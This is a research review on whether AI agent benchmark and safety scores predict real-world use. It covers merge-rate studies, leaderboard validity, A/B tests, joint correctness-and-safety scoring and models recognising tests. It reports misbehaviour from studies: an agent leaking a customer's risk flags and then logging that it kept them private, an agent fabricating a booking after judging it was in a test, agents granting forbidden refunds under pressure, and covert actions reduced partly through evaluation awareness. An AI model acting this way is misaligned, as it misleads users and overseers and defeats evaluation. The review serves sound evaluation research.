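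In METR's view, the study gives only weak evidence that real usefulness is growing more slowly than test scores. Adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that led the field at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than test scores.

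The gap in level appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so pytest's larger gap could be due to the project or to a strict reviewer.

METR's main caveat is that the agents had no chance to revise their patches, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and sends a new version. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents couldn't write acceptable patches, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The study supports the narrower conclusion that a score of 60% doesn't mean an agent can resolve 60% of a project's issues without more work from someone. It doesn't show how much more work is needed, which could range from changing a name to rewriting a patch that misses the bug.

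The newest model in the study is from September 2025, so the 24 points shouldn't be subtracted from current agents' scores. The study has influenced newer benchmarks. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* cites METR's findings among its reasons for grading quality as well as correctness.

### Public scores and hidden scores

Competitions can test prediction with fewer resources. Teams see their scores on a public set of tasks, and the organisers then run the same agents on a hidden set. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), an IBM-led team including Patel and El Maghraoui defines predictive validity as the correlation between agents' ranks on the known tasks and their ranks on unseen ones. They want leaderboards to rank agents partly by how well their results carry over to unseen tasks, instead of by average score alone.

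Three proposed tests, each more severe than the last, use a benchmark about maintaining industrial equipment to check how well scores predict results on new tasks. The mildest holds back a random share of the tasks. The next ranks agents on some kinds of task, such as those about chillers, and checks the ranking on another kind, such as those about hydraulic pumps. The most severe rewords the requests, renames the machines or adds irrelevant details, none of which should matter to an agent that can do the job.

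They also state which results would support their position. The rank correlation should be below 0.85 on at least two of the three tests. In at least 10% of random splits, agents from the top three should drop out of the top five on the unseen tasks. Agents with higher averages should tend to be less stable (a correlation above 0.2), and the new ranking should produce a noticeably different top ten. If these conditions fail in a controlled study, they promise to publish that their position has been refuted.

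*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with one track for planning the work and another for executing a given plan. The correlation between public and hidden rankings was 0.69 on the planning track and −0.13 on the execution track.

Although 149 teams registered, the −0.13 comes from 13 entries, which were unusually alike. They all used the same model (Llama 3 70B), plans and specialised agents, and teams could change only the code that ran the plan. The public and hidden tests had 11 scenarios each, and the 13 entries had just five different public scores. The team that led the public test scored the equivalent of 8 out of 11 on it and 5 on the hidden test, while two other teams rose from 5 to 7.

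If an agent had a 54% chance of success on each of 11 scenarios, which is roughly the average success rate here, luck alone would give its score a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The entries may have differed in ability by much less than that, as the top three agents in the hypothetical example did. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.64 to 0.45. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues conclude that public scores carried no signal about hidden performance, but the interval is also consistent with a modest positive relationship. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* treats the result as only suggestive.

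The two tracks also show that a public benchmark can predict how teams rank on a hidden one without predicting their average score, and vice versa. On the planning track, the public ranking predicted the hidden one fairly well, but average scores fell by 11.3 points. The organisers had used each team's best public submission, which favours lucky runs, and the hidden scenarios covered unfamiliar equipment. On the execution track, the public ranking did not predict the hidden one, but the average score fell by only 1.4 points.

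A short test can produce a correlation below the 0.85 threshold even when agents keep the same order of ability. The expected correlation cannot exceed the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between agents. If both tests have a reliability of 0.6, agents' scores would show a correlation of only about 0.6 even if their true abilities on the two tests were perfectly correlated. A result below 0.85 is therefore weak support for the paper's position unless someone has measured the reliabilities.

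*Beyond Static Leaderboards* describes the existing evidence as "too thin to confirm" its position. It also has no data linking its rankings to results in deployment, such as how often operators override an agent or how many false alarms the agent raises.

The competition's hidden test was still a benchmark, and the same organisers wrote its scenarios and the public ones, using the same tools, environment and style of grading for both. Hidden scenarios can reveal whether teams tuned their agents to the public ones, but not faults that both sets share. If the grader rewarded confident wording, for example, it would do so in both sets, which would make the two rankings agree more closely. A hidden test also lacks operators who phrase requests in their own way. On PHMForge, a related benchmark that the paper reviews, the pass rate fell from 80.6% to 48.6% when the requests imitated operators'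 vaguer wording.

### Agreement between different benchmarks

Comparing different benchmarks avoids some of these shared faults. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* cites an analysis by the Exgentic project, which found rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 across six varied agent benchmarks. Exgentic's researchers took this as a sign that agents are specialised for particular kinds of task and don't generalise robustly.

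But even the lowest of these correlations is positive, so agents that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. A common capability that contributed to all the scores would produce this pattern. In the simplest model, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of each one's correlation with the common capability. Two benchmarks that each correlate with it at 0.92 would correlate with each other at 0.85, and the capability would explain about 85% of the variation in their scores. If each correlated with it at 0.57, they would correlate with each other at 0.32, and the capability would explain about a third of the variation.

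A common capability could explain why results agree across benchmarks, but so could similar scaffolds or graders. If the common-capability explanation is roughly right, a score on an unrelated benchmark is useful for telling a strong agent from a weak one, but much less useful for choosing between two strong ones. Only deployment data can show whether that capability also carries over to deployment.

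### Scores set beside live experiments

Companies can get such data from A/B tests, which randomly assign users to one of two versions of a product and compare the results. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) describes the most careful comparison of this kind. Li, Nath and colleagues at Meta wanted to predict the results of A/B tests on a conversational assistant that uses tools.

Each candidate version answers 4,832 fixed prompts. A model trained on past conversations estimates how likely the user is to start another session within six hours. A formula combines this estimate with other information known in advance to predict whether the new version will raise or lower engagement. Li and colleagues froze the formula, then applied it to 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, making each prediction before the experiment began.

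The live experiments found a clear effect in 68 of the 113 comparisons. The formula predicted an effect in 75, and it was right in 58 of these. The live result was inconclusive in the other 17, and the formula never predicted the wrong direction. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its predictions that were right with the share of real effects it predicted, was 81.1%.

Much of this success came from easy comparisons between models in different capability tiers. The formula includes a label for whether the new model is in a higher or lower tier than the old one, and this label alone was nearly sufficient when the tiers differed. The F1 score was 97.1% for those comparisons and 66.7% for models in the same tier, where the experiments confirmed 25 of the formula's 42 predictions. The estimate of user behaviour contributed little to the 97.1%, since on its own it got the direction wrong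 in 31 of its 32 predictions for models in different tiers.

The 113 comparisons also overlap, because several often share a control group. Li and colleagues didn't plan the split by tier in advance. More importantly for agents, the study measured engagement rather than success. A user may return within six hours because the assistant was helpful or because it got the job wrong.

Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million customers, has a more direct measure of success. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes the bank's agent for customers whose cards haven't arrived. The researchers used models as judges to find failures in each version, such as mishandling a replacement card. They then compared each version's failure rate with a customer-satisfaction score, the percentage of customers who would recommend the service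 minus the percentage who would not.

Versions of the agent with lower failure rates on the judges' tests had more satisfied customers. The two that improved most had failure rates 20 to 25 points lower than the original's and raised satisfaction by about 37 points. One that hardly improved on the tests had little effect on satisfaction. The share of customers who resolved their problem without human staff also rose by 29 points, so handing difficult customers to staff doesn't explain the gains.

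This is good evidence that the tests could detect large improvements. The original version could only search help pages and transfer customers to staff, while later ones could also track a card and send a replacement, so the versions were easy to tell apart. The team also used the test scores to drop weak versions before launch, so nobody knows how those versions would have done with customers.

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Nubank, compared simulated customers with real ones. It tested four versions of the card agent that had already been in use, with the same judges scoring 1,000 real and 250 simulated conversations for each. The simulated conversations produced the same best and worst versions as the real ones, but reversed the order of the middle two. A simpler simulator, built by prompting a language model directly, ranked the best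 version last.

The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.74. With only four versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.77 to 0.99, and a random ordering would do at least as well one time in six. The same judges also produced both sets of scores, so the comparison tests how well the simulated customers stand in for real ones more than whether the judges' scores predict customer outcomes.

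Alcobaça and colleagues ran two live experiments that measured results independently of their simulation. They first used simulation to develop an agent for a wider range of card problems. In an A/B test against the older card agent, the new agent increased the share of cases resolved without staff by 4.9 percentage points (95% interval 4.1 to 5.7) and raised satisfaction by 36.7 points (32.8 to 40.6). They later used simulation to choose an open model from 29 configurations. After further work on its prompt, the chosen model increased the share of cases resolved without staff by another 8.8 percentage points (8.0 to 9.7), with no clear change in satisfaction.

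These results show that agents chosen with the help of simulation can succeed with real customers. They are weaker evidence that these agents were the best candidates. In the first case, the simulation compared the new agent with earlier drafts of the same agent, while the A/B test compared it with a different agent. The rejected candidates did not go live in either case. To measure how often the simulation is wrong, Nubank would have to deploy some of them, at least to a small share of customers.

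In *A/B Agent* (2026), an agent suggests changes to an online product, and a separate model rates each suggestion without seeing later results. The overall ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with A/B test outcomes. 87% of the time, a suggestion that helped got a higher rating than one that did harm. Ratings like these could help a company choose which suggestions to try, but they don't show whether it could use a benchmark to choose between agents.

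### Coding benchmarks and users' ratings

The studies at Meta and Nubank used private tests built for a single product. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) compared public coding benchmarks with user ratings of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The data cover more than 36,000 sessions by 15,000 users, who could give the agent up to five stars each time it finished a task.

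GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of the seven matching types of task. The correlation between differences in benchmark scores and differences in user ratings was −0.11 for this pair of models and 0.66 for another pair. Seven points are too few to establish that the benchmarks worked better for one pair than for the other, since the two intervals (about −0.8 to 0.7 and −0.2 to 0.9) largely overlap.

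The ratings are also sparser than the number of users suggests. Users rated only about 5% of sessions, which left 1,747 rated sessions for three experiments. Chen and colleagues used a model to estimate the missing ratings, which narrowed the intervals by about 40% on average. Users also rate what they notice, so a polite agent that explains its plan may get five stars for code with a hidden bug.

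The same study has a more favourable result for benchmarks. Switching to a stronger underlying model raised user satisfaction by 6% to 8%, while changes to the scaffold, such as planning or memory, had an effect of less than 3%. Users benefited from broad progress in models, even though their ranking of two close competitors differed from the benchmarks' ranking.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built a private benchmark from its own engineers' requests. In *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, Jain writes that the benchmark's rankings follow live measures of developers' experience more closely than those of public benchmarks do. That is plausible, since the tasks come from the product itself. But Cursor made both the benchmark and the live measures, and Jain shows the comparison in a chart without giving a correlation or an uncertainty interval.

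### METR's trials of developer productivity

A coding agent can also be useful by saving a programmer time, even if it doesn't finish the job alone. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a randomised trial at METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to either allow or forbid AI tools, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

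Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%. The result surprised METR and other experts because the leading models of the time could resolve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified by themselves. The merge study later offered a partial explanation, because a patch that passes the tests may still need a lot of work from someone who knows the project.

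The trial's results are now out of date because the tools have changed so much. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, it reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

Both intervals include zero effect, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without it. The trial therefore missed people and tasks that AI was likely to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour,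 which probably made people choosier.

Agents also made time harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. In its February 2026 progress report, METR says that recent models materially speed developers up, but that the detailed results are only very weak evidence of how much. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and trials that assign each developer to work with or without AI throughout.

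Neither trial directly tests a benchmark's predictive validity, because neither compares several agents with known scores. Together, though, they show how quickly evidence about deployment can go out of date. Anyone who cited the 2025 slowdown to dismiss later models' higher scores would have been relying on evidence older than those scores.

### Scores that rose along with real use

People's estimates of how much AI adds to their work have also risen. In a METR survey from May 2026, people estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. These estimates may be too high, because the developers in the first trial misjudged even the direction of the effect. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

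Measures of output depend less on opinion. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put this figure into several economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If agents write longer code for the same job, the gain is smaller. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

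Epoch AI estimated how many hours of effort each contributor's daily work on the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, represented. Among 41 contributors, the share of working days that represented at least 12 hours of effort rose from 7.1% in the third quarter of 2025 to 25.1% in the second quarter of 2026. The share representing at least 24 hours rose from 0.7% to 8.2%. Epoch AI calls this evidence suggestive but not causal, because nobody knows how long the same work would have taken without AI.

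Benchmark scores rose over the same period, as they would if they measured something useful, but any two things that rise over time will be correlated. More people were also using agents, their projects were different, and they had more practice. This trend can't show which benchmark predicts best or whether a five-point lead matters. To find out, researchers would have to give similar teams different agents in the same month, with benchmark scores recorded beforehand, and compare the work the teams finished.

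## Whether safety scores predict safe behaviour in deployment

An airline can learn within weeks whether a new agent resolves more cases than the old one. It takes much longer to learn whether the agent will one day email a passenger list to the wrong person, because serious harm is rare and a few hundred test runs may contain none. Agents also pass safety tests by not doing something, so an agent with no skill at all can pass. And an agent that notices it is being tested may behave differently than it would in deployment.

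### Safe because nothing happened

An agent that does nothing passes some of τ-bench's capability tasks. It would get a perfect score on most safety tests, since it never leaks a password or deletes a record. An agent that tries to do the job but gets stuck early also gets a better safety score, because it stops before it can do such harm.

In *ST-WebAgentBench*, Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2026) gave three agents office work in a web browser, with rules such as asking the user before deleting anything. AWM completed 33.8% of the tasks, and 20% without breaking a rule, so it broke a rule in about 41% of the tasks it completed. WebVoyager completed 12.8%, and 10.3% without breaking a rule, so it broke a rule in about 20% of the tasks it completed. Levy and colleagues attribute WebVoyager's lower share to it seldom getting far enough for the rules to apply, rather than to greater care.

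### Counting success and safety together

In 2026 the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea ran a joint evaluation that scores the two things separately. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes 12 routine jobs, six designed by each institute. Nobody attacks the agent, but it comes across sensitive data as it works. In one job, the agent schedules a meeting with another company and sends everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes it works from include a reminder, meant only for colleagues, to consider suing that company.

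Each job has its own yes-or-no criteria, some for correctness (the meeting is at the right time) and some for safety (the outsiders' email omits the reminder). A language model checks the record of what the agent did against these criteria. Three unnamed models attempted every job ten times in each institute's test environment.

Model B, the best of them, produced these results when Singapore ran the six Korean jobs. Five of the 60 runs hit a limit and don't count.

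| | Fully safe | Missed a safety criterion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 20 | 21 | 41 |
| Missed a correctness criterion | 13 | 1 | 14 |
| Total | 33 | 22 | 55 |

Model B was fully correct in 41 of 55 runs (75%) and fully safe in 33 (60%), but it was both in only 20 (36%). This overlap can't be calculated from the separate correctness and safety scores. It could have been anywhere from 19 to 33 runs, so 20 is almost the worst possible result.

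The agent was fully safe in 13 of the 14 runs where it got something wrong, but in only 20 of the 41 where it got everything right. This gap is probably due to differences between the tasks, not to the mistakes themselves. Two of the tasks were writing up security flaws and copying a private configuration to a public template. When Korea ran the same tasks, agents did nearly everything asked of them in these two, but were fully safe in at most a tenth of attempts. Tasks like these could account for most of the 21 runs that were correct but not fully safe.

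An agent that did nothing would have all its runs in the bottom-left cell and a safety score of 100%. A reckless one would have all its runs in the top-right cell and a correctness score of 100%. Joint scoring gives both of them zero. Levy and colleagues call their version Completion under Policy:

CuP = (1/T) Σ Cₜ × Sₜ

T is the number of tasks, Cₜ is 1 if the agent completed task t, and Sₜ is 1 if it broke no rule on the way. Their three agents completed 24.3% of tasks on average, but the average CuP was 15.0%. Even that is generous, because it counts a task if any of three attempts succeeded, and a clean third attempt doesn't undo a leak in the first. When every attempt had to succeed within the rules, the scores were between 2% and 5%. (All three agents ran on GPT-4o, so the levels are out of date.)

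CuP also fell from 18.2% on tasks with one active rule to 7.1% on tasks with five or more, although completion hardly changed. Levy and colleagues infer that agents lack a robust way of handling several constraints at once. But the drop might only reflect that more rules give agents more chances to break one. If agents completed about 24% of tasks at every level, they broke the single rule in about a quarter of completions. If they broke each of five rules independently at that rate, CuP would be 0.24 × 0.75⁵, or about 6%.

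Like other pass-or-fail scores, a joint score treats a harmless failure and a harmful one alike, so a deployer needs all four cells.

### What the Singapore–Korea evaluation found

Adding up both institutes' runs of all 12 jobs gives these totals.

| | Correctness criteria met | Safety criteria met | Runs fully correct and fully safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85% | 86% | 18% |
| Model B | 89% | 96% | 40% |
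| Model C | 81% | 84% | 22% |

Model B looks close to ready for use judging by the 89% of correctness criteria and 96% of safety criteria it met, but it met all the criteria in only 40% of runs. Much of the gap arises because a single failure is enough to fail a run. An average run had six correctness criteria and about five applicable safety criteria. If the model met each one independently at those rates, it would meet them all in about 40% of runs (0.89⁶ × 0.96⁵ ≈ 0.4). The percentage of criteria met is therefore a poor guide to how many customers would get a correct and safe result, especially for long jobs.

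Baek and colleagues mark a criterion "not applicable" when the agent never takes the relevant action. If the agent never sends the email, for example, they exclude the criterion about the email's contents from the safety percentage. This stops an idle agent from earning credit, but the percentage may then be based on few criteria, so they also report the share excluded. That share ranged from 0% to 19.1%, and was highest for Model C when Korea ran its own jobs.

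The rule depends on a judge applying it correctly. In one run, the agent had to summarise a list of software issues while removing sensitive data, and it read only the issues' titles. The judging model rated this safe because the agent had never opened the sensitive text. A human reviewer marked the criterion as not applicable because the run hadn't tested the agent's ability to remove the data. Such disagreements were uncommon. In a sample of runs, people agreed with the judge on 99.3% of criteria for Singapore and 95.6% for Korea.

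Judges also have to look at what agents do instead of what they report. One agent noted that it must not reveal a customer's internal risk flags, sent them to the customer anyway, and then recorded that it had kept them private.

The two institutes used the same jobs, criteria, models and judge, but built their environments independently. On the Singapore jobs, Model B was fully correct and safe in 58% of Singapore's runs and 35% of Korea's. Nearly all of that difference came from correctness, since the model was fully safe in all 60 of Singapore's runs and in 59 of Korea's 60. On these jobs, its safety result therefore varied less between the two environments than its success rate did.

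### Agents that customers can talk round

In one of the Singapore jobs, a customer asks about a late laptop and keeps demanding the supplier's name and prices, which the agent must not reveal. In Singapore's runs, Models A and C met every correctness criterion but were never fully safe. Model B met every safety criterion in both institutes' runs.

Kirgis and colleagues measured the same weakness on τ-bench. They used 13 of the 25 airline tasks they had found to be sound. In all 13, the simulated customer is instructed to press for an exception to the rules. A language model then searched the records for cases where the agent gave in and granted a credit, refund or upgrade that the policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

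Giving in usually fails the task as well, so pass^5 does register these failures, but mixes them with wrong flights and forgotten bags.

An airline's losses from improper payments depend on how many customers push its agent to make them. Suppose one agent gives in to 10% of the customers who push and another gives in to 40%. In 100,000 conversations, they make 200 and 800 improper payments respectively if 2% of customers push, and 2,000 and 8,000 if 20% do. The airline can calculate these figures only if it has the persuasion rate, the share of pushing customers an agent gives in to, as a separate number.

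Kirgis and colleagues conclude that some models with good scores would probably "degrade catastrophically" with adversarial customers. But thirteen tasks with a simulated customer can't establish that, and both models in their example are old. The result is still a good reason to measure persuasion separately.

### The same models in four configurations

Developers often measure safety by asking a model questions directly, and companies then build that model into an agent. Scaffolds can greatly change capability scores. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether they also change safety scores, and registered the hypotheses and main analysis in advance. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, answered questions on social bias, common misconceptions, flattery (siding with the user's stated opinion) and when to refuse. The study analysed 60,112 of the 62,808 answers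 collected.

| Configuration | What happens | Answers rated safe | Change in points (from unrounded figures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The model answers the question | 75.9% | |
| ReAct | The model can use simple tools before answering | 75.1% | −0.8 |
| Critic | A second call reviews the answer, and the model may revise it | 75.0% | −0.8 |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question up, answers the parts separately and combines them | 68.6% | −7.3 |

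The average stayed about the same with ReAct and with the critic. Both differences fell within the two-point margin that Gringras had set beforehand for treating results as equivalent, which is stronger evidence of stability than failing to find a difference. But ReAct had little chance to affect the average, because the models used a tool in only about 24% of the ReAct runs whose steps were recorded, and without a tool call the scaffold calls the model just once.

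The fall in safety scores under map-reduce may not mean that the models became less safe. Most of the questions are multiple-choice, but the models nearly always dropped the answer options when they split a question up, so in later steps they were answering a different, open-ended question.

In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models the same questions with and without multiple-choice options. Without the options, the share of safe answers rose from 94.3% to 99.2% on bias and from 33.7% to 53.3% on flattery, while accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 85.4% to 76.2%. The two formats had different graders, so these gaps can't be attributed to the models alone. The reported gap for bias has also changed with the analysis, from 16.2 points in an earlier account, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, to 4.8 in the current paper.

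The average can also stay steady while individual models change a lot. Map-reduce changed the average flattery result by only 0.4 points, but Opus 4.6 got 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 got 18.8 points better on the same questions. Gringras therefore recommends testing each model in the configuration that people will use, rather than relying on one combined safety number. The estimated reliability of such a number was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 0 to 0.88.

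None of these models could send an email or delete a file. The study shows that a scaffold can change an answer about bias or flattery, but it doesn't show how a scaffold affects an agent's actions.

### Agents that recognise the test

In the Singapore–Korea evaluation, one agent couldn't open the site where it was supposed to book a flight. It reasoned that this was "a demo/test environment", decided to make up the reservation details and started adding the flights to the calendar. Researchers usually worry that an agent will instead behave better because it suspects a test. In both cases, the result is a poor predictor of how the agent behaves with real customers.

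Suppose an agent recognises a share a of its tests, and causes harm at a rate h₁ when it does and h₀ when it doesn't. The measured rate is

a × h₁ + (1 − a) × h₀

Suppose a model causes harm in 0.1% of runs when it recognises a test and in 1% when it doesn't. If it recognises 80% of tests, harm would appear in 0.28% of evaluation runs. In deployment, where the model seldom suspects a test, the rate would be close to 1%.

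A model's suspicion that it is being tested makes an evaluation less representative only to the extent that the suspicion differs between the test and deployment. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that some tasks are so unusual that a model might suspect a test wherever it encountered them. If deployment includes the same tasks, the model will be equally suspicious there, and the evaluation will still represent its behaviour.

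Researchers measure whether a model recognises tests in two main ways. They look for remarks about a test in the model's reasoning or answers, or they show the model records and ask which come from tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used both methods at OpenAI with GPT-5.2. They also counted how often the model reasoned about the oversight of its work, which they call metagaming.

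| Measure | Alignment evaluations | Real ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate call to the model classifies the record as a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.4% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an evaluation | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about oversight | 62% to 76% | 0.12% |

The classifier was just as good at spotting capability tests, including SWE-bench. It relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. But a model that can identify tests from records when asked may not do so unprompted during a task, so the near-100% figures are more an upper limit on how often it recognises tests while working than an estimate.

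Counting a model's remarks about being tested can miss cases where it recognises a test without mentioning it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares such remarks in evaluations and in real use, warns of this limitation. These remarks aren't always a bad sign. In tests where a user tries to trick the model into breaking its rules, the model sometimes points out the trick, and the report suggests that this may help it resist.

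Models' recognition that they are being tested has probably already affected published results. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) make this point about alignment evaluations in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* describes training that cut covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13.0% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations. Remarks about being in a test rose from 2.3% to 4.5% at the same time, and the researchers think greater awareness probably explains part of the improvement. The 2.2-point rise in remarks is too small to account directly for most of the 12.6-point fall in covert actions, but how much unspoken awareness contributed is unknown.

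### Forecasts from real conversations

Williams and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by building their evaluation from real conversations. They take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use, and the researchers use the rates to forecast how often the new model will misbehave in deployment. After release, the same grading model checks real conversations. On all three measures of recognition, the results for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

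The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the forecasts were right about whether it rose or fell 84% of the time. In the categories that allowed a comparison with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, the forecasts were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

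Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is partly to be expected, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others and stay that way from one model to the next. For the same reason, a forecast that repeats the previous model's rates is hard to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than that forecast in 11 of 20 categories but no better overall. Its advantage was in the categories a developer most needs to know about, those where the rate changed by at least half. It was more accurate in 8 of those 11.

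The least accurate forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the simulation had copied the real environment perfectly.

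That is a serious obstacle for agents, because their actions depend on files, databases and websites that change. Testers can't run an unreleased agent on the live systems, since it might cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers took about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff working with Codex and had a second model imitate the replies of the agent's tools. When the imitator worked only from general knowledge, a judging model mistook its replies for real ones 11.6% of the time. When the imitator had the original record, a copy of the code, examples of past tool replies and read-only access to network services, this rose to 49.5%, where 50% would mean that the judge couldn't tell them apart. The imitation can therefore be very realistic, but the checks against later real use cover single replies in ChatGPT, not long agent runs.

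Outsiders don't have OpenAI's records, but they can make forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data, but were still accurate enough to separate common problems from rare ones.

### How much a clean record rules out

Suppose an agent causes harm with probability p in each run, independently. The chance of seeing no harm in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence:

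p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Runs without harm | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% |

If a company sees no harm in 300 tests of an agent, the agent could still have 10,000 harmful conversations among the million it handles each year.

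The n in the formula is often smaller than the number of runs. Model B was fully safe in all 60 of Singapore's runs of its own jobs, but these were ten repeats of each of six jobs. For another repeat of the same jobs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 5%. For a new job of a similar kind, the sample size is closer to six than to 60, so a failure rate as high as 39% would still be plausible.

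Only runs that expose the agent to the risk should count. If the agent reaches the sensitive data in 60 of 300 runs and the grader records no harmful actions, the upper bound on the rate of harmful actions is 5% of such encounters. If the grader notices only half of the harmful actions, the bound doubles to about 6/n, where n is the number of runs that count.

Some harms are too rare for this approach to detect reliably. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of containing one.

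One suggestion is to test more of the risky situations and then correct for their true frequency. If all the harm came from the 1% of customers who push the agent hardest, 300 clean runs with such customers would limit the estimated harm to at most 1% of their conversations, or 0.01% of all conversations. Random sampling would need about 30,000 clean runs for the same bound. The reduction in runs depends on knowing where the harm comes from, and testers can't learn from old conversations about dangers that arise only when an agent gets new tools.

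### Risks with no questions at all

If a test contains no task that could reveal a particular harm, a perfect score is compatible with any rate of that harm. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) looked for such gaps by comparing widely used benchmarks with the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, which lists capabilities and tendencies that could make a general-purpose model dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted 194,955 questions from six benchmarks into these categories, after a trial on 597 questions in which it agreed well with human experts. The researchers then grouped the categories under four large-scale risks, and a question can count towards more than one risk.

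| Risk | Relevant questions | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm | 3,396 | 1.7% |
| Cyberattack | 1,595 | 0.8% |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% |

Even these figures overstate the coverage. Most of the 88.2% are questions where a wrong answer counts as making something up, including ordinary exam questions. Of the 844 questions on loss of control, 813 concern misalignment with human intent, and most of those ask about ethical theories. In the whole collection, five questions test autonomy and none test whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research.

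Prandi and colleagues see this as a blind spot in how the field evaluates AI, but their sample is too narrow to support that conclusion. All six benchmarks are sets of questions, and the researchers deliberately left out coding benchmarks. A multiple-choice exam is unlikely to show whether a model can copy itself to another computer. Developers and government institutes test some of these abilities with agents. OpenAI, for example, used SWE-bench to help track the risk from autonomous action. The count does show that high scores on these six benchmarks are almost no evidence about loss of control.

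## Checks to run before relying on an evaluation

Users of a benchmark can check for many of these faults before relying on its scores. The checks take anywhere from minutes to months, so it makes sense to start with the quickest.

| Check | Main cost | What a good result permits the user to claim |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim | An hour's thought | Nothing yet, but it settles what would count as evidence |
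| Run trivial baselines and a reference solver | Minutes to hours of computing | Correct work can pass, and these trivial agents mostly fail |
| Audit grades and read logs | Days of reading | Most recorded passes and failures are right |
| Repeat runs and vary the scaffold | Paid model use | The result holds for this agent, in these scaffolds, on these tasks |
| Compare tasks with the intended use | Days of staff time | The result is relevant to these parts of the job |
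| Test against an outside outcome | Weeks or months | The agent does the job this well under the conditions of the trial |

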